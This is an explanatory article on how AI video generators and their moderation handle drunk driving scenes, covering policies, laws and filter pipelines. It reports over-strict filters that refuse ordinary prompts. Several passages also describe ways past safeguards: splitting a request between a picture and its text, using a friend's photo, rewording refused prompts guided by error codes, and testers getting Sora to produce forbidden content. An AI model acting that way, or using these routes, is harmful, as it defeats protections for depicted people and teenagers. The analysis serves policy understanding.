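# Drunk driving scenes and the guardrails on consumer AI video generators

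## What is a guardrail on a video generator, and what was the drunk driving case?

An AI video generator is a program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a short video clip, often realistic and usually with sound. The prompt can also include a picture or an existing clip. Technology companies offer these programs to the public as apps and websites, and they try to prevent some uses of them. A guardrail is any rule, filter or product limit meant to prevent such uses, such as a clause in the terms of use, software that screens prompts, or a setting that keeps strangers from using someone's face. Guardrails are easier to write against material that almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make, such as sexual images of children, than against dangerous or illegal conduct, which films, news programmes and road-safety campaigns show every day. Drunk driving is one of the harder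 cases because it is a crime that kills people and also a common subject of comedy and drama.

The documented drunk driving case dates from October 2025 and involves Sora, a video app from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In a column headlined *Friends took my face with the viral Sora app*, a Washington Post columnist described watching a video of himself "getting arrested for drunken driving". Other clips showed him burning an American flag and confessing to eating toenail clippings. None of these events had happened, but the clips looked real enough that he did a double take. According to the rest of the headline, he laughed at first and then got scared.

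OpenAI had designed the app so that friends could do this. Sora was a social network as well as a generator. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025) in the week of the launch described a feed made up entirely of generated clips about ten seconds long, with a small text box for making more. According to a second NPR report, carried by Michigan Public (2025) two weeks later, new users filmed themselves from several angles and recorded themselves speaking. The app then held a reusable copy of the person's likeness, meaning the recognisable face, body or voice, which OpenAI called a "cameo". As The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley’s hottest new social network* (2025) explained, users could keep the cameo to themselves or open it to friends or everyone on Sora, and they could delete videos others had made with it. A friend with permission could make a video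 of the person just by typing a description of the scene.

The arrest clip probably didn't break any rule, or didn't clearly break one. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that the company's rules banned impersonation, scams and fraud, and that videos of real people had extra guardrails against nudity and graphic violence. New users also ticked boxes agreeing not to make videos that contained "violence or explicit themes", depicted children or featured people without their consent. A fake arrest need not contain any of these if its subject has opened his cameo to his friends. The closest rule is the ban on harassment and bullying, which the app cited in some of its refusal messages. But whether a prank amounts to bullying depends on the relationship between the people involved and where the clip is shared, and a filter that checks only the prompt and the video has little information about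 either.

The weak point was consent, because the columnist's friends had permission to use his face, and under the app's basic settings that permission covered scenes he didn't know about. OpenAI later partly addressed the problem. *Creating with Sora safely*, its revised account of the safeguards, describes a stricter setting that users could turn on to guard against embarrassing uses of their likeness.

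The case is limited evidence of how video generators treat drunk driving, because the clip showed an arrest and not the driving. There is no known published test in which someone asked a generator for a drunk driver at the wheel and reported the result. Any account of how these tools treat the driving itself therefore has to be inferred from their rules, how their filters work, and related cases.

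In its first weeks, Sora let ordinary users make videos of traffic crime and encounters with the police. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described the closest parallel to the drunk driving case, a clip in which police confront the likeness of the boxer and internet personality Jake Paul after a hit-and-run. The later of the two NPR reports mentioned fake footage of King stealing and speeding away from police. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a clip of Ronald McDonald in a police chase was among the most popular on the app just after its release, and realistic police body-camera footage was popular too. OpenAI paused the use of King's likeness after his daughter Bernice complained that the videos were disrespectful to her dead father, not that they showed him speeding.

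### What people fear from such a clip

The most obvious fear is that a funny clip makes a lethal act look harmless, since a ten-second joke can easily end before anyone gets hurt. The federal road-safety agency counts more than ten thousand drunk-driving deaths a year in the United States, defined as deaths in crashes where a driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, gave Sora 2, the version behind the app, its "Unacceptable Risk" rating, and one of its concerns was risky behaviour shown in a lighthearted style. This fear rests on the assumption that such scenes influence how viewers themselves behave, which neither the column nor the rating tests.

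The columnist was frightened by the loss of control over his own face. Few people would believe the toenail confession, but a false clip of a drunk driving arrest can do real damage because respectable people do get arrested for drunk driving, and an employer or relative who saw the video might have no reason to doubt it. Jake Paul had opened his cameo to other users, and Scientific American described viral clips in which he appeared to shoplift from a Taco Bell and hold up a 7-Eleven. On October 8, 2025, he posted a TikTok video threatening to sue. Justine Ezarik, a YouTuber known as iJustine, also let anyone use her face and asked people not to abuse it. One account promptly posted a series of degrading clips of her. The account later disappeared, and Ezarik said she watched how others used her cameo so that she could delete anything unacceptable.

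Deleting a video this way does not remove copies that people have already saved and posted elsewhere. For those copies, OpenAI relied on labels. In *Launching Sora responsibly*, it promised that all videos at launch would carry a visible watermark and a metadata signature that follows the C2PA industry standard. It also said its internal search tools could trace a clip back to Sora. These measures help a viewer who already suspects a fake and knows where to look. They address only the harm to the person shown. A clip of an invented drunk driver having fun defames nobody, and neither consent settings nor watermarks would make it less appealing.

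Teenagers are a separate concern, partly because they are the newest drivers and partly because apps like Sora attract them. OpenAI had parental controls for ChatGPT, and Common Sense Media thought they could help, but only if parents knew about them, linked accounts and got the teenager's agreement. Even then, a determined teenager could get around them. The concern remained after the app closed. Green (2026), in *Sora Shuts Down*, warned parents that teenagers who had used Sora were looking for replacements, some much riskier than others. Green was writing for BrightCanary, which sells monitoring software to parents and so has an interest in the warning, but the observation is plausible.

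Another suspicion is that if this scene gets through, worse ones do too. The Post column is weak evidence for this, since its clip may have been within the rules. *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025), a report by the campaign group Ekō, is better evidence. Ekō's testers used teen accounts to make videos of drug abuse, self-harm and school shootings, which OpenAI's own policies forbade. The same month, Fortune (2025) carried an Associated Press story on a letter in which the consumer group Public Citizen accused OpenAI of a pattern of rushing unsafe products to market. Mathieu Samson, who runs an AI filmmaking agency and had used Sora to make a fake toy commercial alluding to Jeffrey Epstein, told the Post that there were not enough filters. He expected OpenAI to add more and people to find ways around those as well.

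### How a generator turns a prompt into video

Most current generators are diffusion models, named for the way engineers train them. Engineers gather a very large collection of clips with written descriptions, usually compress the clips to save computation, and add random noise in varying amounts, from light grain to complete static. A neural network receives each noisy clip with its description and estimates the noise. Each time the estimate is wrong, the training software slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers. Over a huge number of repetitions, those numbers come to capture regular links between words and moving pictures, such as how headlights sweep across a wet road or how a police officer stands at a car window.

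To make a new clip, the software converts the prompt into numbers that steer the network. It starts with pure random noise and works on all the frames, or a long run of them, at once, which keeps a driver's face the same from one moment to the next. The network estimates the noise and the software removes a little of it, often repeating this dozens of times until a coherent scene remains. A final step expands the compressed result into full-size frames, and newer systems also produce matching sound. Users can also guide the process with pictures and clips, which is how a real person's face gets into an invented scene. The first public version of Sora accepted text, images and video and returned up to 20 seconds of high-definition video, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* of December 2024.

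### Classifiers, thresholds and two kinds of error

No step in that process checks whether a scene is lawful or wise. The network produces a picture for "a drunk man drives home" just as it does for "a sober man drives home". A developer can leave certain material out of the training clips, but this has limited effect on a scene like drunk driving, which combines things that are harmless separately. A model trained on cars, bottles and swerving can put them together even if no training clip showed drunk driving.

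Companies therefore add checks around the model. The usual sequence is to scan the user's input, generate the clip if the input passes, and scan the clip before the user sees it, as McDowell (2026) sets out for the video company Runway in *Moderation in Real Time*. The scanner is a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text, image or video is to belong to a forbidden category. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists prompts, video frames, audio transcripts and users' comments among the things the company ran through such models.

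The company picks a threshold based on which mistakes it would rather make, and the system blocks any request or clip that scores above it. Suppose a classifier for violent content gives a prompt 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same classifier, the user gets a refusal if the threshold is 0.5 and a video if it is 0.8.

A classifier can miss a request or clip that breaks the rules, or it can block one that follows them, which is a false refusal. Raising the threshold causes more misses but fewer false refusals, and the number of false refusals avoided for each extra miss depends heavily on how rare forbidden requests are. In an invented example, users send 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 break the rules. At the lower threshold, the classifier catches 90 percent of the forbidden prompts and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest. At the higher threshold, it catches 70 percent and wrongly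 blocks 0.5 percent.

| Threshold | Forbidden prompts blocked | Misses | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 1,980 |
| 0.8 | 700 | 300 | 495 |

More than two thirds of the people the strict setting turns away have done nothing wrong, even though its percentages look accurate. The looser setting wrongly refuses about 1,500 fewer people but lets through 200 more forbidden requests. Which is better depends on what is forbidden. Nearly everyone would accept the false refusals to block sexual images of children, but many people would not accept them to block a comic scene with a drunk uncle and a car. A better classifier reduces both kinds of error, but at any given level of quality the company still has to choose which kind to reduce at the expense of the other.

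Both errors depend on the company's policy. A clip of fictional drunk driving that passes the filter is a miss only if the policy forbids such scenes, whether or not road-safety campaigners dislike it. In press reports, "the guardrails failed" can mean that a filter let through something the company bans, or that the company never banned it. The Ekō clips are misses, while the columnist's arrest looks more like a gap in the rules.

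False refusals attract less press, but they are easy to find. The Markup's *How we tested AI generated dance videos* (2026) describes a guardrail that blocked a dance prompt because it featured a "politician in a suit" but accepted it with "man in a suit" instead. Google's Veo 3.1 model blocked similar prompts when the testers used Google's consumer apps, Gemini and Flow, but not when they used the programming interface Google offers to software developers. The model was the same, so the difference came from the product around it. A claim that Veo blocks or allows a scene is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the user accessed the model.

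Users seldom learn which check stopped them. NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* reports that Sora usually produced a clip in under five minutes and that rejected prompts brought up the message "This content may violate our content policies", with no specific rule or score. Someone whose drunk driving scene was rejected this way would not know whether the problem was the alcohol, the danger or a real person's name, and would naturally reword the prompt and try again.

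### The tools on offer in December 2026

OpenAI closed Sora on April 26, 2026, and there is little sign that safety complaints were the reason. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Closing Its One-Stop AI Slop Shop Sora Is a Cautionary Tale*, a commentary by writers who were glad to see Sora go, begins by noting that OpenAI paid for every clip, at an estimated $15 million a day, whereas users of an ordinary social network bear the cost of making the content.

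Google has the broadest range of the remaining companies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* presents a model that takes many kinds of input and can create and edit, "starting with video", and the company still lists Veo alongside it as a generator of cinematic video with sound. Elon Musk's company xAI has Grok Imagine, which lets people generate clips and share them directly on X, the social network. In late 2025, as *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* recounts, X users exploited Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Several countries responded with investigations and bans, and the abuse continued after xAI had promised to deal with it.

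Meta launched Vibes, a feature of its AI app for making and sharing generated videos, a few days before Sora appeared. The best-known Chinese generators are Kling, from the short-video company Kuaishou, and Seedance, from ByteDance, which created TikTok. When Sora came out, The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that Meta's and Google's tools could already produce real-looking people, and that OpenAI had gone further by encouraging users to make videos of specific ones. Sora's design therefore had a lot to do with the use of a real person's face in the Post case, but not with the drunk driving, since any general-purpose generator could attempt a roadside arrest with an invented driver.

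Runway sells mainly to filmmakers and other creative professionals. In November 2026 it revised its content rules to allow sword fights, shootouts and horror in fiction while keeping firm limits on material meant to cause real harm, according to gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026). The written policy no longer matched what the filters allowed, and filmmakers had complained that the moderation was inconsistent or too strict for ordinary genre work. Users can now flag decisions they think are wrong. Runway is also preparing models that stream video while they generate it. McDowell concedes that viewers of these streams will see the pictures before the last safety check has run.

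## What do company rules and the law say about showing dangerous or illegal acts?

Google, xAI and Runway all publish rules on what people may make with their generators, but none of those rules mention alcohol or driving. A drunk driving scene therefore falls under broader clauses about dangerous or illegal conduct. Whether it is allowed usually depends on whether the clause forbids showing an act, promoting it by making it look attractive, or teaching someone how to do it or get away with it. Most clauses on dangerous conduct forbid promoting or teaching it, but not showing it.

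The prompt "a drunk man laughs as he drives home at night" depicts drunk driving but doesn't teach anyone anything. It could be seen as promoting drunk driving, because the man is enjoying himself and nothing bad happens to him before the clip ends, but a viewer could also find his laugh pathetic or sinister. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed the moderation policies of 14 web-based AI tools and found that they comprehensively outlined how moderation works. Even a comprehensive policy can leave it unclear whether such an ordinary scene is allowed.

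### The scene with an invented driver

The rules are easiest to apply to clips that give instructions. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates illegal activities, such as instructions for making or obtaining illegal substances, goods or services. A clip in which the drunk man explains which back roads avoid the police checkpoints would probably break that rule, but in the test prompt he only laughs and drives. "Facilitates" is broad enough that someone at Google could argue it includes making an offence look easy, but that isn't the natural reading. The policy also covers Google's newer video tools, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the technical summary for one of them, confirms.

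Google's second set of rules, *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, describes how its own system should behave. The app is meant to avoid producing anything that would "encourage or enable" dangerous conduct with harmful consequences in real life. Drunk driving is certainly such conduct, so it matters whether a clip plays it for laughs. A clip that makes the drive look fun arguably encourages it. However, Google presents these guidelines as aspirations, and a clip that falls short of them isn't automatically a breach by the user who asked for it.

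The rules for Grok Imagine, xAI's generator, now carry the name SpaceXSI. The version in force since 14 August 2026 forbids users to "promote or engage in" illegal, harmful or abusive activities with the service or its outputs (SpaceXSI, 2026). Because the clause includes outputs, it also covers what people do with a clip after making it. One user might put the laughing driver in a comedy sketch, and another might post the identical clip with a caption recommending the drive home. Only the second clearly promotes drunk driving, and a filter that checks the prompt could not detect the difference. The rules also forbid promoting "critically harming human life", which could in theory include drunk driving but seems aimed at more deliberate harm.

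Meta's Community Standards, which cover what people post on Facebook and Instagram, are similar. For years they have prohibited promoting or facilitating certain crimes while allowing people to discuss crime or draw attention to it. These are mostly crimes against people, animals or property. An invented drunk driver on an empty road doesn't fit that description well, so a clip of him made in Vibes and shared to Instagram would probably be allowed unless the person posting it recommended drunk driving.

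Companies choose the verbs in their rules with some care. Adobe (2026), whose design software includes generative tools, tells users not to "glorify" graphic violence or "promote" self-harm. The same guidelines use "depict" for nude minors, because the company wants to ban the picture itself.

Runway's March 2026 usage policy bans content that "depicts, facilitates, or promotes" self-harm, terrorism or violent extremism (Runway, 2026). For dangerous acts in general, it bans only showing minors taking part. The policy therefore doesn't clearly forbid "a drunk man laughs as he drives home", but it does forbid the same clip with a drunk sixteen-year-old at the wheel. A clip with a child asleep in the back seat is harder to judge, because Runway applies a stricter standard to harmful content whenever a child appears but doesn't specify how much stricter. Runway also warns that its list of prohibitions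 isn't exhaustive, so users can't assume that anything not listed is allowed.

As written, rules on gore can be stricter on a film that shows what drunk driving does to people than on one that leaves it out. Runway prohibits graphic violence, and gore such as exposed bones and organs. A road-safety film that continues to the crash and shows the injuries might break this rule, while a comic clip that ends with the drunk man still driving doesn't.

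Exceptions for art and education could correct this. Google may allow otherwise forbidden content for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. But the exception is at Google's discretion, so a filmmaker can't know in advance whether a particular scene qualifies. SpaceXSI's policy has no comparable exception.

In November 2026, Runway announced a policy revision that allowed film-style violence. Its March policy had banned "graphic violence" without distinguishing fiction from other content, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, found that text still in place on 21 October. According to gen-ai.news, the remaining limits cover gore without context, non-consensual scenarios and the sexualisation of minors. Users can report clips that the filters wrongly allowed or blocked.

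The announced change concerned action, horror and thrillers, not reckless driving, so it supports allowing the laughing driver only by analogy. It would be strange for a company to accept a shootout in a thriller but refuse a drunk driver in a comedy. Runway says it generally aims to prevent "inherently harmful" content while preserving creative freedom. Sexual images of children are inherently harmful because making the image is itself an abuse. A fictional drunk driver does harm only if the clip changes what somebody later does, so Runway should probably allow the scene under its stated aim.

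| | Google | SpaceXSI (Grok Imagine) | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depicting dangerous or illegal acts | No general ban | No general ban | Banned when a minor takes part |
| Promoting them | Gemini should not "encourage" dangerous activities | Banned | Banned for some subjects, such as self-harm |
| Giving instruction | Banned for illegal activities | No separate rule | No general rule |
| Alcohol or driving | Not named | Not named | Not named |
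| Teenagers | No video generation in Gemini under 18 (March 2026) | No separate standard for teenage users | Stricter standard when a child is shown |
| Real people | Consent required | No defamatory or false portrayal | Permission required |
| "A drunk man laughs as he drives home at night" | Probably allowed, unless the laugh counts as encouragement | Probably allowed, unless the clip counts as promotion | Probably allowed, but no clause settles it |

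### When the user or the driver is a teenager

In March 2026, according to a Google help page, the Gemini apps did not offer video generation to anyone under 18. A sixteen-year-old whose account had an accurate birth date therefore could not request a drunk driving scene, whatever the content rules allowed. The age limit does not stop teenagers from watching videos that adults generate. A later version of the page, *Generate videos with Gemini Apps*, describes a button that sends a finished clip to YouTube, where teenagers could come across it.

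Grok has been much easier for teenagers to reach. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published in January, found that the Grok app was rated 13+ in Apple's store and Teen in Google's, and criticised Grok's poor age verification. SpaceXSI's August policy forbids sexualising or exploiting children but has no separate rule on dangerous scenes that teenagers ask for, so it treats a teenager's request for the laughing driver the same as an adult's.

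Runway pays more attention to age in two newer products, Characters and Game Worlds, which let users build interactive characters and games. Users may not base a character on the face or voice of anyone under 18, and they may not make characters or games intended to engage people under 18. The second rule applies regardless of subject, so it would prohibit a gardening game aimed at teenagers as well as a drunk driving game.

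In October 2025, Meta announced that teenagers' Instagram accounts would roughly follow the American PG-13 film rating. Instagram would hide some risky stunts from them and block searches for words such as "alcohol", and Meta's AI would avoid replies that would seem out of place in a PG-13 film. This standard is closer to the subject than anything in the other companies' rules. It still doesn't settle whether the test prompt is acceptable, since characters in PG-13 films drink and drive badly, and the rating depends a good deal on tone.

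### When the driver has a real face

The companies are much stricter about real people. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, counts using someone's image without consent as misuse. The main policy also forbids harassing, bullying or "insulting" others, which is broad enough to cover many pranks. The help page lists attempts to generate forbidden content among the signs of misuse, so a user can get into trouble even if no clip was generated. After repeated violations, Google may remove a user's access to the AI tools or restrict their whole Google account, though the user can appeal.

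The arrest clip of the Washington Post columnist would have been harder to make with Google's personal avatars, its equivalent of Sora's cameos. When Google added avatars to its video editor Vids, it limited them to adults in certain regions and restricted each one to the account holder's own likeness. The account owner has to make the recording, and Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* tells owners not to let minors record themselves. A user can generate a video of himself driving drunk, but he has no setting like the one that made the columnist's clip possible, which lets friends use a person's likeness.

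A user might get around this by uploading a photograph. Google requires users to have rights to the images they upload and tells them not to make or share videos that deceive, harass or harm others. Someone who took a holiday photo of a friend may well own the copyright in it without having the friend's consent to appear in a fake arrest. The consent rule forbids the clip, but a filter can't determine from the photo what the friend agreed to. Google has been more cautious about speech. Gemini Omni Flash can change what people say in existing footage, and in May 2026 Google DeepMind was restricting that ability while it studied how to release it safely. Without such a limit, a user could alter a real video of a colleague so that he appears to confess to driving home drunk.

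Runway bans using another person's image, video or voice without permission. This rule has the same weakness as Sora's consent system, because permission to use someone's face can cover scenes that person never imagined. Runway also bans content meant to harass, bully, intimidate, defame or abuse someone, but that rule depends on the maker's intention, and friends playing a joke would deny meaning any harm.

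Of the three companies' rules, SpaceXSI's best fits the arrest clip and most clearly supports the columnist's position. It forbids depicting a person "in a defamatory manner or portraying them in a false light". "False light" is a term from American privacy law for publicity that gives a highly offensive false impression of someone. A realistic video of a sober man being arrested for drunk driving gives such an impression if viewers take it as real. The clause doesn't mention consent, so permission to use the man's face wouldn't obviously excuse the clip.

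Once someone posts a clip, the platform's rules also apply, and these don't necessarily prohibit a video just because it is fake. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overruled Meta's decision to leave a deepfake of a local politician on Facebook because the video contained hate speech against refugees. A fake of the same politician driving drunk would contain no hate speech, so a complaint about it would need another basis.

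### Disney's contract with OpenAI

The owner of a fictional character can demand much more than any of these policies require. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters to OpenAI for use in Sora, along with costumes, props and vehicles, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* reported that the deal excluded the voices and likenesses of Disney's performers. According to Axios, the deal also included a "voluminous brand appendix" of uses Disney did not want its characters associated with, and a joint steering committee to monitor what users made.

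Axios did not publish the appendix, but Disney probably did not allow Mickey Mouse to be shown driving drunk, since its business depends on parents trusting its characters. Such a rule would have little to do with road safety. Disney would object to a drunk Mickey even if the clip ended with his arrest and a warning about alcohol. McDonald's had no comparable agreement when a clip of Ronald McDonald in a police chase became one of the first popular clips on Sora.

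A contract can be this strict because it covers a known list of characters and the owner helps enforce it. Nobody owns the generic figure of a drunk man, so nobody can negotiate similar terms for it. The agreement was short-lived. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and press reports then said that Disney would not go ahead with the investment.

### What the law requires

The main laws on speech, AI and online safety in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China do not require a generator to refuse a fictional drunk driving scene. They deal mainly with false claims about real people, labelling and what children see.

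American law goes furthest in protecting drunk driving scenes. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against selling depictions of illegal animal cruelty and declined to create a new exception to free speech for them. The next year, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, it struck down a California law that banned selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that games are protected speech, like books and films, and that a state can't restrict them just because their violence is unsuitable for children. California needed a compelling reason and a law narrowly designed to serve it. The state's psychological studies showed correlations at best, and some effects were as slight as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. Seven of the nine justices voted against the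 law, two of them on the narrower ground that it was too vague.

A state that ordered generators to refuse fictional drunk driving would probably face the same test. It would need good evidence that the clips cause people to drive drunk, and it would have to explain why it left films and television alone. The main legal doubt is whether a generator's output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, declined to treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech. A clip that a person requests and describes looks closer to the games in *Brown* than to a chatbot's replies, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

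The legal exceptions to free speech roughly match the verbs in the companies' rules. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish speech that is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A ten-second clip of a laughing driver is very unlikely to meet that standard. Publishing instructions is legally riskier. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so Google and Runway can refuse to generate any scene.

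Defamation law applies when the driver is a real person. In the United States the claimant has to show, among other things, that the clip makes a false factual claim that would damage his reputation. Drunk driving is a crime, so a fake arrest would easily damage his reputation, and the difficult question is whether viewers would take it as fact. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) the Supreme Court protected a parody advertisement in which a well-known preacher appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother, because no reasonable reader would have believed it. Realistic video weakens that defence, at least for a scene as believable as the columnist's arrest. A public figure also has to prove that the maker knew the clip was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This is fairly easy to prove against the person who typed the prompt but much harder to prove against the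 company. American courts have also not settled whether Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what users post, protects a company whose own model produced the video.

The European Union's AI Act deals mainly with whether viewers know that a video is AI-made. Article 50 requires companies that provide generators to mark their output as artificial in a form that software can detect. People who use a generator to make a deepfake must disclose that it is one. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The video of the columnist's arrest meets that definition, but a scene with an invented driver on an invented road may not.

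The disclosure duty is lighter for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. The maker must still disclose the artificial content, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The duty doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so it would probably not have applied to the columnist's friends. A properly labelled video of a drunk driver satisfies Article 50. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market some extra months to add the machine-readable mark, but proposed no delay for disclosing deepfakes.

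The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 focuses more on the content itself. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to protect them from harmful material. The strictest duties cover pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A second group includes realistic depictions of serious violence or injury, and content that encourages or gives instructions for a challenge or stunt "highly likely to result in serious injury". Drunk driving isn't named in either group. The clip of the laughing driver could count as a dangerous stunt if someone posted it as a dare for others to copy, but probably not if it was posted as comedy. The Act also requires services to assess other content that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. A regulator could in principle use that provision if it had evidence that drunk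 driving clips pose such a risk.

Even then, the service would have to protect children from the clip, but adults could still make and watch it. The Act also applies mainly to services where users encounter one another's content, such as feeds like Vibes or X. It largely doesn't cover a generator that only returns a private clip to the person who asked for it, unless the generator also works as a search engine or produces pornography. The Act therefore has more to do with how a drunk driving clip spreads than with whether a generator should make it.

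China regulates the generator directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, prohibit providers from generating content that the law bans, including incitement to crime, obscenity and political offences. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and distributing it, correct the problem (for example, by retraining the model) and report to the authorities. Separate rules require providers of face and voice editing tools to tell users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. Since September 2025, providers have also had to put visible labels on generated video and hidden ones in its metadata. These rules set the minimum for Kling and Seedance when their owners offer them to the public in mainland China. The 2023 measures exempt services that aren't available to the public there, so the versions sold abroad can follow looser rules.

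A comic drunk driving scene doesn't incite crime in any ordinary sense, but Chinese regulators have wide discretion, and companies there have good reason to be cautious. The most relevant Chinese rule is in the regulations on minors and the internet that took effect in January 2024. Anyone who makes or distributes content that may lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour must display a prominent warning before it. Platforms may not place such content in prominent positions, such as the home page or the top of a trending list. A comic drunk driving scene could well fall under this rule.

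## How is a request checked, from the prompt to the finished clip?

Companies apply their content rules mostly through software. When someone types "a drunk man laughs as he drives home at night", the system checks the user's account, then the prompt and any uploaded picture, then the finished clip, and checks again if the user posts it. The fullest description of these checks comes from OpenAI, which published system cards (technical summaries of a model and its safeguards) for Sora in December 2024 and Sora 2 in September 2025. OpenAI no longer runs either model. Google and Runway have documented parts of the systems they run today.

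### The account and the prompt

Before the user types anything, the system first checks the user's age and account record to decide whether to offer video and how strict to be. OpenAI limited the original Sora to adults. It opened Sora 2 to teenagers but applied stricter thresholds to anyone it believed might be under 18, so it could have refused a teenager's drunk driving prompt and accepted the same prompt from an adult. This check takes almost no computing, but its accuracy depends on the company's estimate of the user's age, and OpenAI was still working on age prediction when Sora 2 launched.

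Runway also suspends accounts that make too many blocked requests, according to *Content Moderation System*, its page for software developers. A user who keeps rewording a refused prompt therefore risks suspension, even if he thinks the refusal was a mistake, though he can appeal.

Next, the software checks the prompt itself. The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of forbidden words and phrases that the software compares with the text. OpenAI kept blocklists for several categories of content. They are fast and need little computing power, but they ignore how a word is used. A blocklist that included "drunk" would stop the laughing driver, but also a road-safety campaign and a scene in a pub.

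Sora also ran prompts through a moderation classifier that OpenAI offers to other companies, and refused any prompt that the classifier flagged. A third filter was a version of GPT, OpenAI's language model, customised for a few topics such as deceptive content and material belonging to other people. A language model can assess a whole sentence, but it takes longer than a blocklist. To avoid adding to the user's wait, OpenAI ran this filter while the video model was already generating the clip. As a result, the company sometimes pays to generate a clip that it then throws away.

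Google Cloud, which sells access to the Veo model to businesses, publishes the categories its filters use. Most of them, such as sexual content, hate, vulgarity and photorealistic celebrities, have little to do with drunk driving. The two that could apply are "Dangerous content", described as "Potentially dangerous content", and "Violence", described as "Violent content". The descriptions don't specify whether "dangerous" refers to what happens in the scene or to what the clip might cause. What the laughing driver does is dangerous, but it's much less clear that a clip of him would be. A version that ended in a bloody crash could fall under violence instead. Google also has a general category for safety violations that fit nowhere else.

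When one of these filters blocks a request, the error message can include an eight-digit support code. The code 62263041, for example, stands for dangerous content. A developer who received it for the drunk driving prompt would know that the filter blocked the request as dangerous, and could revise the prompt so that the car is parked.

Runway's failure codes show the stage at which a request was refused. According to Runway's *Task Failures*, a code that begins with SAFETY.INPUT means the moderation system rejected something the user supplied, and SAFETY.INPUT.TEXT means the prompt text was the likely cause. A code that begins with SAFETY.OUTPUT means the prompt passed but the system rejected the finished video.

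Developers can loosen some filters. Runway lets developers choose less strict moderation of recognisable public figures. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes both configurable and fixed filters for its Gemini language models. The fixed ones include the filter for prohibited content, which mostly catches child sexual abuse material.

### When software rewrites the prompt

Some companies have a language model rewrite short prompts in more detail before the video model receives them, because short prompts tend to produce dull or inaccurate videos. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes a tool that can add visual description, camera movements, speech and sound effects. It is on by default for Veo 2, an older model, and developers can switch it off. If the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, Google sends the rewritten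 version back to the developer.

The drunk driving prompt has ten words, so a developer could read what the rewriting software had added. The software might add an open bottle on the passenger seat and a car drifting across the centre line, or soft street lighting and a song on the radio. A classifier for dangerous content would probably give the first version a higher score, so the result of the prompt check can depend on whether it runs before or after the rewriting. When OpenAI evaluated the first Sora, it applied its classifiers to rewritten prompts or to finished videos.

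OpenAI also used rewriting as a guardrail. Its language model removed the names of public figures, gave people specific attributes and described branded objects in generic terms. A prompt for a famous actor driving drunk in a particular make of sports car would have become one for an anonymous man in a generic sports car. This protects the actor and the carmaker, but it doesn't remove the drunk driving.

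Newer models can add to the story without a separate rewriter. Google tells developers that Gemini Omni Flash will by default try to make several shots and build an interesting narrative from the prompt. A request for a laughing driver could end with him arriving home, with police behind him, or in a ditch. A prompt check can't assess the ending because it runs before the model generates one.

### Uploaded pictures

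A user can also start from a picture, such as a photograph of a friend in a car. The system then has to judge the picture, the text and the two together. Google's *Veo*, a technical report on the third version of the model, illustrates the problem with the caption "image of a pig", which is harmless until someone pairs it with a video of a person from a marginalised group. A drunk driving request can be split in a similar way, with a photo that shows a man at the wheel and text that doesn't mention a car, which might read "he is very drunk and keeps laughing".

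OpenAI designed Sora's language-model filter for such cases to review the uploaded pictures, the prompt and the output together. Luma, another video company, also checks both prompts and pictures. In the help page *What is the Generation Failed error and do my credits get refunded?*, Manoila tells users that either the prompt or the picture may have triggered the filter and advises them to change both.

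Most of the documented checks on pictures are about who appears in them. The original Sora rejected pictures of real children as starting points for video. In OpenAI's test, its age classifier correctly labelled 1,555 of 1,589 realistic images of children and wrongly labelled 36 of 1,370 realistic images of adults as children. The classifier also checked text for references to minors, and if it found one, Sora tightened its thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content. A prompt about a drunk sixteen-year-old driver would have triggered the stricter thresholds, but drunk driving fits none of those categories unless somebody gets hurt.

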